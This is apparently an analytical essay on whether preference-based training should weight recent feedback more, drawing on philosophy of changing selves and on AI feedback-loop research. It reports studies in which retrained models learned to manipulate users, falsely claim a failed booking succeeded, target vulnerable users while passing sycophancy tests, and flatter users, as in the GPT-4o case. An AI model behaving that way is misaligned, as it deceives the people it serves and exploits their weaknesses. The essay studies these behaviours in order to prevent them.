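Whether single or married, the person prefers the other situation. A single person who rates being married at 8 and being single at 6, and follows that latest preference, will marry and then dislike being married. Bykvist compares how the person rates each situation while in it: −2 for being married and 6 for being single. Staying single is therefore better.

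More information doesn't always remove the conflict between two versions of the same person. Someone who wants to marry only if they would still be glad of it afterwards will drop the idea if they learn they wouldn't be. But someone who wants to marry for religious reasons may want it whether or not they would enjoy it.

*Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time* (Bykvist, 2022) applies the same rule to attitudes that change with age. If someone loves an adventurous life when young and a quiet one when old, we should judge each period by how they feel about it at the time.

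Preference optimisation should produce answers that suit people's preferences at the time they use those answers. Recent comparisons matter because they are usually made closest to that time. This aim also means giving less weight to preferences about things people haven't tried, however recent those preferences are. If users vote today for an assistant that argues with them, their reactions after a month of arguments are better evidence of what they prefer than the vote.

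Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects that people may care about what happens to them later, and that ignoring this is arbitrary. Someone who loves grapes but expects to dislike them in old age probably doesn't care whether they eat grapes then. Loving grapes only means that they would enjoy some now. But a young person might mind that they will own a certain ring in old age. That attitude is about the later period, and Bykvist leaves it out when judging how well off the person is while young.

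Most comparisons between answers, like the wish for grapes, express what someone wants now. A reader who prefers the shorter answer has no view on what they should read in two years, so discounting that comparison once it is old doesn't go against anything they wanted for the future. The January instruction about betting is different, because the user meant it to apply on nights when they would want the opposite, and discounting it would defeat that purpose.

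### The claims of past selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives past preferences a larger role. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. Leaving out uncertainty about outcomes, the present self should choose the option $a$ with the highest weighted average value:

$$U(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(a)$$

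$U_i(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the self at time $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight, with all the weights adding up to one. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew interprets this as giving every past self a weight of zero.

Pettigrew's counterexample is Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band. She gave up time with friends to practise, and studied hard because she knew music might not pay. Two weeks ago she lost that ambition, and now she wants to study physics at the university where her earlier work has won her a place. Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to the past selves whose sacrifices she benefits from. He compares her to a young woman whose grandmother set aside her own interests to teach her, and who takes account of her grandmother's wishes after her death.

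Suppose Blandine's present self values physics at 10 and the band at 8, while her past selves valued physics at 2 and the band at 10. She should choose physics if her past selves have a total weight below 0.2, and join the band if they have more.

One weakness of the comparison is that Blandine abandoned her ambition, whereas the grandmother never gave up her wish. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's past selves also kept its values for as long as it existed. This reply is convincing only if a person consists of separate selves, and he accepts that the strength of the comparison depends on that. If Blandine is one lasting person who changed her mind, her earlier ambition has a weaker claim.

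Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to few old comparisons. Someone who spent ten seconds choosing between two recipes made no sacrifice that benefits them now. The argument matters more for long projects. If a user has worked on a novel for three years and, after one bad evening, asks an assistant to delete it, the assistant has a reason to check first.

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how people may weight their different selves, so his theory doesn't supply a discount factor. He suggests giving more weight to selves with a closer connection to the present one, such as shared memories or values. These may not be the most recent selves. Someone recovering from a brief obsession may have more in common with who they were last year than with who they were last week.

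### Choices that misrepresent the chooser

The evidence premise can fail when people make choices under pressure. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who values facing death without religion. On his deathbed, Bill is terrified and wants a priest. Economists often describe temptation as a temporary change of preferences, which would mean that Bill now prefers to have a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values, but that terror has disrupted the usual link between his values and his actions.

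Brenda, another atheist in the book, converts after spending several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. On the way home she has a car accident, and she too calls for a priest before she dies. Her choice reflects a real change of values. No one could tell her apart from Bill using only a record of choices and dates.

Recency weights can go wrong when a user is tired, because tiredness makes choices less reliable. Suppose a user picks the answer they really prefer 90% of the time when rested (odds of 9 to 1) and 60% of the time when tired (1.5 to 1). The Bradley–Terry model uses the logarithm of these odds, so a rested choice should count about 5.4 times as much as a tired one. But with a discount factor of 0.95 a day, tonight's tired choice counts 5.4 times as much as a rested choice from 33 days ago. If the user's preference hasn't changed, the weights should be the other way round.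 Anger can also make choices misleading, as when a user who has just lost a file rejects every cheerful answer.

Some people reverse their choices in a predictable way. Parfit describes a bias towards the near, in which people's concern drops fastest over the immediate future. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of months until they get it. In March, they value £60 due in May at £20 and £100 due in June at £25, so they plan to wait for the £100. In May, they value the £60 at £60 and the £100 at £50, so they take the £60.

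The latest choice is now the impatient one. Parfit doubts that this bias toward sooner benefits always comes from a mistake, because some people would keep it after thinking clearly and imagining both outcomes vividly. But he also holds that the timing of a benefit makes no difference to a person's interests. So a person's latest choice can be sincere and still be bad for them.

People also adjust their preferences to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People with such adaptive preferences have unconsciously come to want less because their options are poor. Suppose an assistant writes clumsy Welsh, and its Welsh-speaking users gradually come to prefer answers in English. Giving more weight to their newest comparisons would make the assistant favour English even more,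 and the developer would have less reason to improve its Welsh.

Elster considered whether a preference reverses when the options change, which can help distinguish adaptation from learning. If the users return to Welsh once the assistant writes it well, they had probably adapted to its poor Welsh. If they try good answers in both languages and still choose English, they have probably learned which they like better. Elster didn't object to every such adjustment. He contrasted unconscious adaptation with deliberately shaping one's own wants, as someone with a bad knee might by learning to enjoy swimming instead of running.

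### Judgements after acting on an answer

A later judgement is more informative when the person has found out how an answer worked in practice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension built to collect such judgements. When someone talks to a chatbot about one of nine practical topics, such as travel or homework, the extension asks them to rate the answer on a five-point scale. If they later open an email on the same topic with similar wording, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it shows them the conversation again and asks whether they would change their ratings.

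Eight people used the extension for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how their ratings changed.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

People mostly judged the answers more harshly the second time, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities. The p-value for clarity, 0.068, suggests that the changes came from very few people. If the 29 falls had been independent, it would have been far smaller. The researchers probably compared each person's average ratings, in which case just four people could produce that value.

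The interviews give clearer examples of learning from experience. One participant confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Another tried a suggested recipe and found parts of it confusing, although the study hadn't collected ratings for that conversation.

A related email doesn't prove that someone acted on an answer. The study also had no comparison group that rated answers again without such a prompt, so it can't separate the effect of experience from the effects of time or of answering the same questions twice. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of the chatbot's tendency to agree with them.

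Recency weighting would give the two ratings nearly the same weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 a day, a rating loses only 9% of its weight in 44 hours. A developer who has good reason to trust the second rating more should replace the first with it.

These ratings also don't show which of two answers people would prefer after acting on one, because stricter standards lower people's ratings without changing which answer they prefer. Researchers could show people both answers again, but most people would have tried only one.

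### Which changes should a system follow?

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several marks of legitimate preference change, meaning a change that gives others reason to follow the new preference. There is no settled list. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, remarks that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy. Four cases help to compare the proposals:

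- A patient preferred a fast-acting drug, then learned that it often damages the kidneys. She now prefers a slower one.
- A man who grew up without religion converts after a year of attending a church. He now wants advice that fits his faith.
- A gambler asked his assistant in January to refuse all betting tips. After months of free bets from a betting app, he asks for tips at midnight and says he enjoys betting.
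- After a terrorist attack, the share of the public who would let assistants report suspicious conversations to the police rises from 30% to 60%.

#### New information or reasons

A change in preference is easiest to justify when someone has learned something relevant. The patient is the clearest case, because she always wanted a safe and effective treatment and now knows more about which drug that is. The gambler has learned nothing that makes betting a better idea. The attack gave the public some information, but one event may be weak evidence of the overall risk or of whether reporting conversations would reduce it.

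This test is too strict on its own. The convert may not have learned any fact that would persuade an outsider, and people who become parents often come to value time with their children more without having been wrong about any fact. A system that accepted only changes based on new evidence would hold people to many values they had sincerely given up.

#### Endorsement on reflection

Another test is whether people approve of the change when they are calm and well informed. The patient and the convert probably would. The gambler may approve at night but regret it the next morning. To find out whether the public would approve, researchers would have to ask again after the fear had faded.

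However, a change in someone's values can itself lead them to approve of the change. Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who is choosing between a police job and a conservation job. She values self-direction fairly highly now, but police work would probably make her value conformity more, and she might then be glad she chose it. Members of a cult may also approve of having joined. Asking people before they change doesn't solve the problem, since a committed atheist would probably reject a future conversion that they would later welcome.

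#### Consent to the process

People sometimes choose to change their own preferences. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness but wishes he valued fun a little more. Giang could spend more time with his friend Gail, knowing that her attitude would influence him. If he does, he has agreed to both the process and the result.

The patient agreed to hear about side effects, and the convert chose to attend the church, though perhaps without expecting to convert. The gambler accepted the app's terms but never agreed to let it make him keener on betting, and the public didn't agree to the scare.

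If people consented to a change in their preferences, that is a good reason to follow it. Lack of consent is still a poor reason to reject a change, because nobody agrees in advance to most of what shapes them as they grow up.

#### Freedom from manipulation

A change in preference is suspect if somebody, who could be the assistant's developer, caused it by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. The free bets are a reason not to follow the gambler's new preference if the company designed them to weaken his self-control. Whether the public's change is suspect depends partly on whether politicians or journalists exaggerated the danger. Even the patient's change would be suspect if the maker of the slower drug had invented the kidney damage.

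It is hard to say where manipulation begins, because advertising and a friend's enthusiasm can both influence people without giving them reasons. People can also make bad choices without being manipulated. Someone grieving may decide, unprompted, to give away everything they own.

#### Keeping the ability to reconsider

Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023) argues that a change in someone's values is illegitimate when the process behind it undermines their ability to decide for themselves how their values develop. By this standard, a religious convert's change is legitimate if he can still read critics of his faith and leave the church, but not if the church cuts him off from everyone who disagrees. Ammann also warns that AI systems could prevent legitimate changes by holding people to their old values.

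| Case | New information | Endorsement | Consent | No manipulation | Able to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convert | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Yes, without pressure | Yes, if free to leave |
| Gambler | No | Only at night | No | No | Doubtful |
| Public | Some | Unknown | No | Depends on the coverage | Yes, if the policy is reversible |

No single test gives the right answer in all four cases. Requiring new information could rule out the convert's new preference, and requiring consent would rule out most ordinary changes. Requiring only endorsement would let in the cult member's new preference. Manipulation and the loss of the ability to reconsider are better treated as reasons to pause before following a new preference, even if the person endorses it.

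An assistant should therefore follow the patient's new preference at once, and follow the convert's in its conversations with him. It should keep the gambler's January instruction for the night and let him change it after a waiting period that he agreed to when he gave it. The developer should wait several months and ask the public again before making a lasting change to how the assistant treats private conversations.

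A developer who applies these tests gains some power over users and could dismiss any unwelcome change as illegitimate. Waiting periods that users choose for themselves reduce this danger because they don't depend on the developer's opinion of betting. For low-stakes preferences, such as whether to use bullet points, the assistant should follow the latest request.

### Newer and older majorities

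In pooled data, preferences can appear to change because different people gave the feedback, even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 1,000 users compared two answers, A and B, 50 weeks ago, and 70% preferred A. This week 200 other users compare them, and 70% prefer B. With a discount factor of 0.95 a week, A's fitted share is 41%, so training favours B. If all 1,200 people still use the assistant and nobody has changed their mind, 63% of them prefer A.

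Answering more recently doesn't by itself give the later group authority over the earlier one. A new parliament may repeal an old law because the present electorate chose that parliament, and that electorate includes people who voted last time. Similarly, a developer who wants the present majority's view should sample everyone who now uses the assistant, including people who answered before. If most of that sample prefers B, the newer majority can reasonably decide a shared default on a matter of taste. If users can each choose their own setting, neither majority needs to decide for the other.

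Pettigrew also thinks that a group owes some consideration to people whose sacrifices have justly benefited it. Later users might owe something to volunteers who spent months reporting harmful answers, even if those volunteers no longer use the assistant. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to similar principles, arguing that nobody may throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it. Pettigrew replies that nearly every political system enforces some positive obligations. Even if Pettigrew is right, the volunteers' preferences would get only some weight, and those of later users could still outweigh them.

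### Promises and rights

Some earlier decisions shouldn't count for less as they get older. Pettigrew imagines Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his future pension payments to charity. He expects that after he retires he will want to give the money to his children instead, so the scheme makes the decision irreversible. If the latest preference always took priority, nobody could make a commitment like this.

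Someone who makes a promise to another person can't cancel it just by changing their mind. Suppose a developer promised users that it would never reveal their conversations to other users. Newer comparisons that favour more revealing answers don't release the developer from that promise. Only the users can do that, each for their own conversations.

Even the same user may not always be able to release the developer from a promise. According to Pettigrew, Parfit argued that people can cancel a promise made to their earlier self only if they still have a strong psychological connection to that self. This condition would be too strict for a promise about the length of emails, but it gives some support for keeping to the gambler's instruction through one bad night.

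Rights also protect individuals against majorities, whether the majority is new or old. If most users came to enjoy answers that exposed strangers' home addresses, those strangers would still have the same right to privacy. Their interests may not appear in the comparisons at all, since they don't choose between the answers.

Discounting can weaken such protections if they exist only as training comparisons. With a discount factor of 0.95 per week, 1,000 two-year-old comparisons in favour of withholding home addresses would count about as much as five new ones. The developer should instead write the protection down as a rule and test whether the model follows it after each round of training.

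Fixed rules can outlast the reasons for them, and people who never agreed to an old rule may fairly ask to change it. The developer can allow for this by reviewing the rules openly and giving the people they protect a say. But a protection shouldn't disappear just because nobody has collected new comparisons about it.

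## When the system helped to change the preference

An assistant can change the preferences on which its developer later trains it. Suppose it praises every draft that users show it. After a year some users expect praise, and when they compare two answers they pick the flattering one. The result is a feedback loop:

1. The assistant's answers change what some users like or believe.
2. Those users compare new answers, and their choices reflect the change.
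3. The discount gives these choices more weight than the ones people made before they used the assistant.
4. The developer trains the next model on the weighted data. It gives more of the answers that users have learned to like, and the cycle repeats.

The loop can also run when all comparisons are weighted equally, but comparisons from before the assistant's release then keep their full weight and slow it down. The date of a comparison doesn't help detect the loop, because a preference people picked up from the last model looks as recent as one they picked up from a friend.

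### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. People compare a plain answer with a flattering one. In four batches of 1,000 comparisons, collected before anyone used the assistant, 40% prefer the flattering answer. The developer then releases a model that always flatters because of a fault in its training.

After each release, users move 40% of the way towards the style they have been reading, so support for flattery rises from 40% to 64% after the faulty release. The developer then collects another 1,000 comparisons, retrains on the whole record and releases a model that always writes whichever style has more than half the weight. The recency weights halve with each new batch, which matches a discount factor of 0.95 a week and a new batch about every 14 weeks.

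| Batch | Recency weights: support for flattery | Recency weights: fitted share | Equal weights: support for flattery | Equal weights: fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 52% | 64% | 45% |
| 6 | 78% | 66% | 38% | 44% |
| 7 | 87% | 76% | 23% | 41% |
| 8 | 92% | 84% | 14% | 37% |

With recency weights, one faulty release is enough to make flattery permanent. By the eighth batch, the model appears from the data to give people exactly what they want. With equal weights, the four older batches outweigh the fifth, so the next model writes plainly and support for flattery falls.

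Equal weighting also changes people's preferences. Support for flattery falls from 40% to 14% because users move towards whatever the model writes. But equal weighting makes the outcome harder to overturn. To reverse the verdict at once, the faulty release would have to move users five-sixths of the way towards flattery, compared with about a third of the way under recency weighting.

Testing the two rules on later choices wouldn't reveal the problem, because using either rule helps to make its prediction come true. The test would therefore favour the rule the developer already uses. After batch 5, the recency-weighted fit is 52% and the equally weighted fit is 45%. If the developer releases the flattering model, support in the next batch is 78%, which is closer to 52%. If the developer releases the plain one, support is 38%, which is closer to 45%.

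The same numbers could result from a welcome change. If the new style were to admit uncertainty in answers, and users came to value this through experience, recency weighting would follow an improvement that equal weighting would undo.

### Reward functions that the system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$, moves to state $s_{t+1}$ and receives a reward. They add the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges the action. The system's action can change this state too:

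$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action. Since each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, the same action can be good according to one and bad according to another. A designer who wants to add up the rewards over $H$ steps must therefore choose which cognitive state judges each step:

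| Objective | Total to maximise | Judge of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The person at the start |
| Real-time reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The person at that step |
| Final reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | The person at the end |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ | One cognitive state $\theta^*$ that the designer considers correct |

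The main example is Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or not. Bob doesn't want to see them, even if he were to become a believer. But seeing them would make him a believer, and he would then always want more.

Real-time reward favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist if the interaction lasts at least three steps. He rates the first conspiracy theory at −100, but once he believes, he rates each later one at +100. Final reward favours converting him even in a single step, because it counts only the preferences he has afterwards. Under initial reward, the system leaves Bob alone if he starts as a non-believer. If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one, and would even push him back if he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Under privileged reward, the result depends on whether the designer treats Bob's preferences as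 a believer or as a non-believer as the correct ones.

Another example suggests that initial reward is unsafe even for someone who starts with sound preferences. Derek, whom the researchers adapt from Parfit's book, wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this initial ambition will push him into writing and keep him at it even after he comes to hate the life. Privileged reward has the same effect if the designer picks the early, ambitious Derek as the judge.

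#### Users who become easier to please

Real-time reward can also favour influence that nobody wants. In one of the paper's examples, a person values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence would put them in a state where they rate everything 20 points higher, so being left alone is worth 25 and being influenced 20. They would rather be left alone in both states, but a system that maximises real-time reward keeps influencing them because 20 points a step is more than 5.

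This kind of influence affects thumbs-up ratings but not pairwise comparisons, where the extra 20 points cancel just as a stricter standard does. Comparisons give no protection when users come to prefer the assistant's own style to the alternatives, as in the flattery example, because that changes the gap between the two answers.

### Which objective recency weighting serves

Of these objectives, Son and colleagues liken NS-DPO to privileged reward, because they treat present preferences as the most important, and to initial reward, because future users will use a model that reflects preferences from their past. Both comparisons are reasonable for a single training run, but they support the method less than they might seem to.

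NS-DPO's likeness to privileged reward would hold for almost any fixed dataset. Carroll and colleagues note that a score function fitted to feedback from many people at many times is a mixture of their cognitive states, and that any fixed mixture counts as a privileged reward. Ordinary DPO therefore qualifies too, with a different mixture. Calling a reward privileged also doesn't show that the preferences it favours are right. Designers usually justify a privileged reward by giving good reason to think one judge is correct, but the only reason in NS-DPO's case is that the feedback is recent. Even if that were reason enough, the judge wouldn't quite be the present user, because a weighted average of past preferences may not match those of any actual person at any time.

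This is closer to initial reward, except that someone who first uses the assistant a year later never held the preferences it serves.

Carroll and colleagues also describe standard training on human comparisons as similar to final reward, because people compare answers after reading them. If an answer wins a reader over through flattery or false confidence, that reader has already been influenced when they judge it. NS-DPO learns from the same kind of comparison, and reweighting the comparisons doesn't change who judged the answers or when.

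### One training run or many

A single run of NS-DPO doesn't directly reward the model for changing people, for example by making future users easier to satisfy. All the comparisons predate the trained model, so nothing it does after release can change its training loss. The model may still influence its users, and the comparisons may already reflect the influence of earlier models.

Repeated retraining can amount to such a search, even if each run uses only past data. Carroll and colleagues show this for a recommender that always picks the video it predicts will lead to the most watch time over the whole session. After each release, the developer records how long people watched and updates the predictions. A video that makes people want more of the same leads to long sessions, so its predicted watch time rises and the next version shows it more often. If the predictions are accurate enough,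 repeating these steps leads to the same behaviour as using reinforcement learning to maximise session length directly. Real recommenders are messier, with poor predictions, changing audiences and extra filters.

Whether a model is rewarded for changing users' preferences depends on what the developer measures. A comparison of two answers covers a single exchange, so retraining on comparisons alone doesn't reward an answer for its effect on next month's choices. Choosing between models over a longer period can reward that effect. Suppose a developer tests two models for three months and keeps the one whose users approve of it more at the end. If that model got its lead by shifting users' tastes towards its own style, the developer has unintentionally selected it for changing people. Strongly discounting older feedback adds to this, because the influenced users' choices then dominate the next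 training set.

Retraining also has an advantage over leaving a model fixed. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that replans at each step to suit the person's current preferences, which is close to frequent retraining with a strong discount. That system stops pushing Derek as soon as he dislikes being a poet. It doesn't help Bob if he has become a believer, because he keeps asking for conspiracy theories. Recency weighting can correct influence that people come to regret, but it reinforces influence that also leads them to approve of it.

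### Evidence from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports the most detailed experiments on training with user feedback. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, on the reactions of simulated users. A second language model played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest model, treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained on those. Each round started from the previous model's parameters but used only new feedback, so this was in effect a sliding window one round long.

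The tests covered four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-like talks, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as gambling or drinking. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking requests, the booking tool always failed. The model learned to claim success, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
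- In political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with even extreme opinions.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and also in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It appeared even when only 2% of the users in the therapy-like talks rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model.

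This is good evidence that repeated training on fresh approval can lead a model to exploit users' weaknesses. It is weaker evidence for the full loop, because the simulated users judged answers the same way throughout. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour feedback gaming, and reserve a stronger term for deep and lasting changes in people's preferences or values. The advice setting comes closest to the loop, since users who took the harmful step then had a good experience and gave higher ratings, but the researchers admit that this set-up is unrealistic. They also didn't run a version that kept feedback from earlier rounds at equal weight, which would have shown whether favouring the newest feedback made the behaviour worse.

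### Evidence on shared beliefs

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study the complete loop, but for beliefs about facts. In their mathematical model, a language model and $N-1$ users estimate the same unknown number. The users make noisy measurements and also learn from the language model, which learns from them. Each user treats the language model's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what it learned from that user.

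The outcome depends on trust. The language model counts each user's stated evidence at a fraction $\lambda_1$ of its claimed strength, and users count the language model's at a fraction $\lambda_2$. Suppose there are 100 users and both fractions are 0.11. If each user reports one unit of evidence, the language model counts 11 units in all and passes its estimate back, and each user counts it as $0.11 \times 11 = 1.21$ units. The old evidence has grown by a fifth without anyone measuring anything. With fractions of 0.09 it would have shrunk to 0.81. The general condition for growth is

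$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

Qiu and colleagues prove that, above this threshold, the group fails to settle on the true value with probability one. Chance errors from the early rounds circulate and grow faster than new measurements can correct them. All 15 simulated runs at 1.1, just above the threshold, settled on a false value, while the runs at 0.9 moved towards the truth.

This matters for recency weights because old opinions can reappear in new comparisons. A comparison made yesterday can repeat a preference the user learned from last year's model, which had learned it from comparisons made the year before. A discount based on dates weights that comparison as new evidence.

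The model leaves out much that could break the loop, including fact-checkers, conversation between users, and any source of knowledge for the language model other than its users. The threshold is also harder to reach in a large population than the formula suggests, because people tend to trust each member of a large group less.

The researchers also ran a simulation in natural language, with GPT-4.1-Nano playing 100 people who consulted a supposed expert about one of four contested questions, such as whether a falling population is good for the young. The same model played the expert, whose views came only from those 100 people. Opinions converged and confidence rose. In one run, two opposed camps had merged into one after 200 rounds. But the researchers specified in the instructions how far the simulated people should trust the expert, so the simulation shows what follows from high trust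 and doesn't measure how much trust real users have.

To study real use, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a record of conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages fell abruptly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower. They regard this as the first real-world evidence of such a loop, though in some cases diversity rose over time. A new release can also change who uses a chatbot and for which tasks, so the timing alone doesn't show that the model narrowed anyone's views. A narrower range of messages also doesn't show which answers people prefer.

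### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which user approval misled the company. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

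The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

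In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), posted on its forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. "Short-term" here means approval given soon after an answer, not greater weight on recent comparisons, so the case doesn't test a recency weight. The update did include "fresher data", but OpenAI doesn't explain what that meant or separate its effect from those of the other changes.

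The case doesn't show a completed loop either, because OpenAI withdrew the model within days and hasn't reported training a successor on the reactions of people who had grown used to it. But it does show that users can approve of a model that serves them badly, and that their approval can outweigh trained testers' doubts. If the update had stayed for a year, new comparisons would have come from people used to flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly users at 500 million.

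Measuring satisfaction over a longer period makes clickbait a worse strategy for a recommender, because clickbait gets clicks at first but loses users' trust later. However, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a longer horizon also gives a system time to benefit from slower kinds of influence, such as habits that keep people coming back. They prove that real-time reward favours influence over a long enough period whenever the influenced person would, on average, give higher rewards than the uninfluenced one ever could.

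### Feedback from people who haven't used the model

A developer can look for influence by comparing users of a new model with people who haven't used it. Suppose the developer picks 2,000 users at random, gives half of them the new model and leaves the rest on the old one for another month. Both groups judge the same stored pairs of answers before and after that month.

| Group | Prefer flattery before | Prefer flattery after | Change |
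|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 40% | 64% | +24 points |
| Old model | 40% | 41% | +1 point |

The new model caused about 23 points of the change, with a margin of error of around four. Until the developer understands why, it should train on the choices of the group with the old model. If both groups had moved to 64%, something other than the new model would have caused the change, and the developer could reasonably give the older comparisons less weight.

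To find out whether a model has changed people's tastes, researchers have to ask both groups to judge the same answers. In an ordinary trial of a new model, each group reacts to the answers it receives. That shows which model people like, and OpenAI's users liked the flattering one.

AI has had some influence on the old-model group too, through the earlier version and perhaps other companies' chatbots. Its members also read text that the new model wrote for other people. The comparison therefore measures only what the new model adds, and it could miss influence that builds up slowly over many releases. Averages can also hide harm. If the new model moves 2% of users by 50 points and nobody else, the overall figure changes by one point. The experiments with simulated users suggest that training can produce this pattern, so the developer should also check groups that may be easy to influence.

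### A minimum weight for earlier data

Another remedy is to guarantee a minimum share of the total weight to comparisons from before the model's release, however old they get. In the flattery example, the discount leaves them 48% of the weight after batch 5. A minimum of 50% would barely help, because the fitted share for flattery would still be 52%. A minimum of 60% would bring the flattery share just below half, and the next model would write plainly.

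The right minimum depends on how strong the influence is, which the developer doesn't know in advance. A minimum also blocks welcome changes. At 60%, the model doesn't follow a new preference until 65% of current users hold it. Above five-sixths, the model wouldn't follow the new preference even if all current users held it.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues give a further reason for caution. They mixed older preference data, judged by human annotators for helpfulness and safety, into every round of training. Even when the older data made up 75% of the total, it didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, and it made the model look better on safety tests. This data came from general collections, so perhaps few of the comparisons resembled the conversations in which the model was learning to manipulate people. A minimum weight on earlier comparisons is more likely to work if they cover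 the same kinds of conversation.

Filtering the new feedback worked somewhat better. The researchers used another language model to remove conversations in which users had rewarded harmful answers. This often reduced the harm, but on booking requests the trained model switched from falsely claiming success to discouraging people from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

### Do these remedies freeze people in their past views?

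All of these remedies defer to people who have not yet used the model, and their preferences aren't always better. Someone who uses a good tutor for a year may come to prefer a hint to a finished solution. A developer who trained only on the choices of people without that experience would miss what the tutor's pupils had learned. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that serves his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

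The same paper examines three objectives that try to avoid both manipulation and lock-in. The first judges the system by the preferences people would have developed without it, which allows for change but does not allow for helping people change for the better. The second forbids any effect on how preferences develop, which leaves inaction as the only option in most of the paper's examples. The third accepts influence only if every version of the person, before and after, considers the result at least as good as having no system. This would let an assistant help someone who is stuck between becoming a cook or a teacher, because each possible future self prefers either career to staying stuck, but it would permit no influence in Bob's case. The researchers conclude that designers must choose between being overly cautious and making contested judgements about which influence is acceptable.

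The objection is therefore strong against using earlier preferences as the permanent target of training, but weaker against using them as a check. If people who haven't used the model change their minds in the same way, the developer can discount the old data as usual. If only the model's users have changed, the developer can delay retraining on that change and find out what produced it, looking for signs that it was legitimate, such as new information or the absence of manipulation. In the tutor's case, pupils who prefer hints can explain why, and their results on new problems can support them, while users who have come to expect praise may have no such reason.

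Any minimum weight on old comparisons should also expire, so that they don't override current users' preferences indefinitely. Delaying a change to the shared model needn't stop individual users from getting what they want, since a user who wants hints, or even flattery, can ask for them and have the assistant remember.
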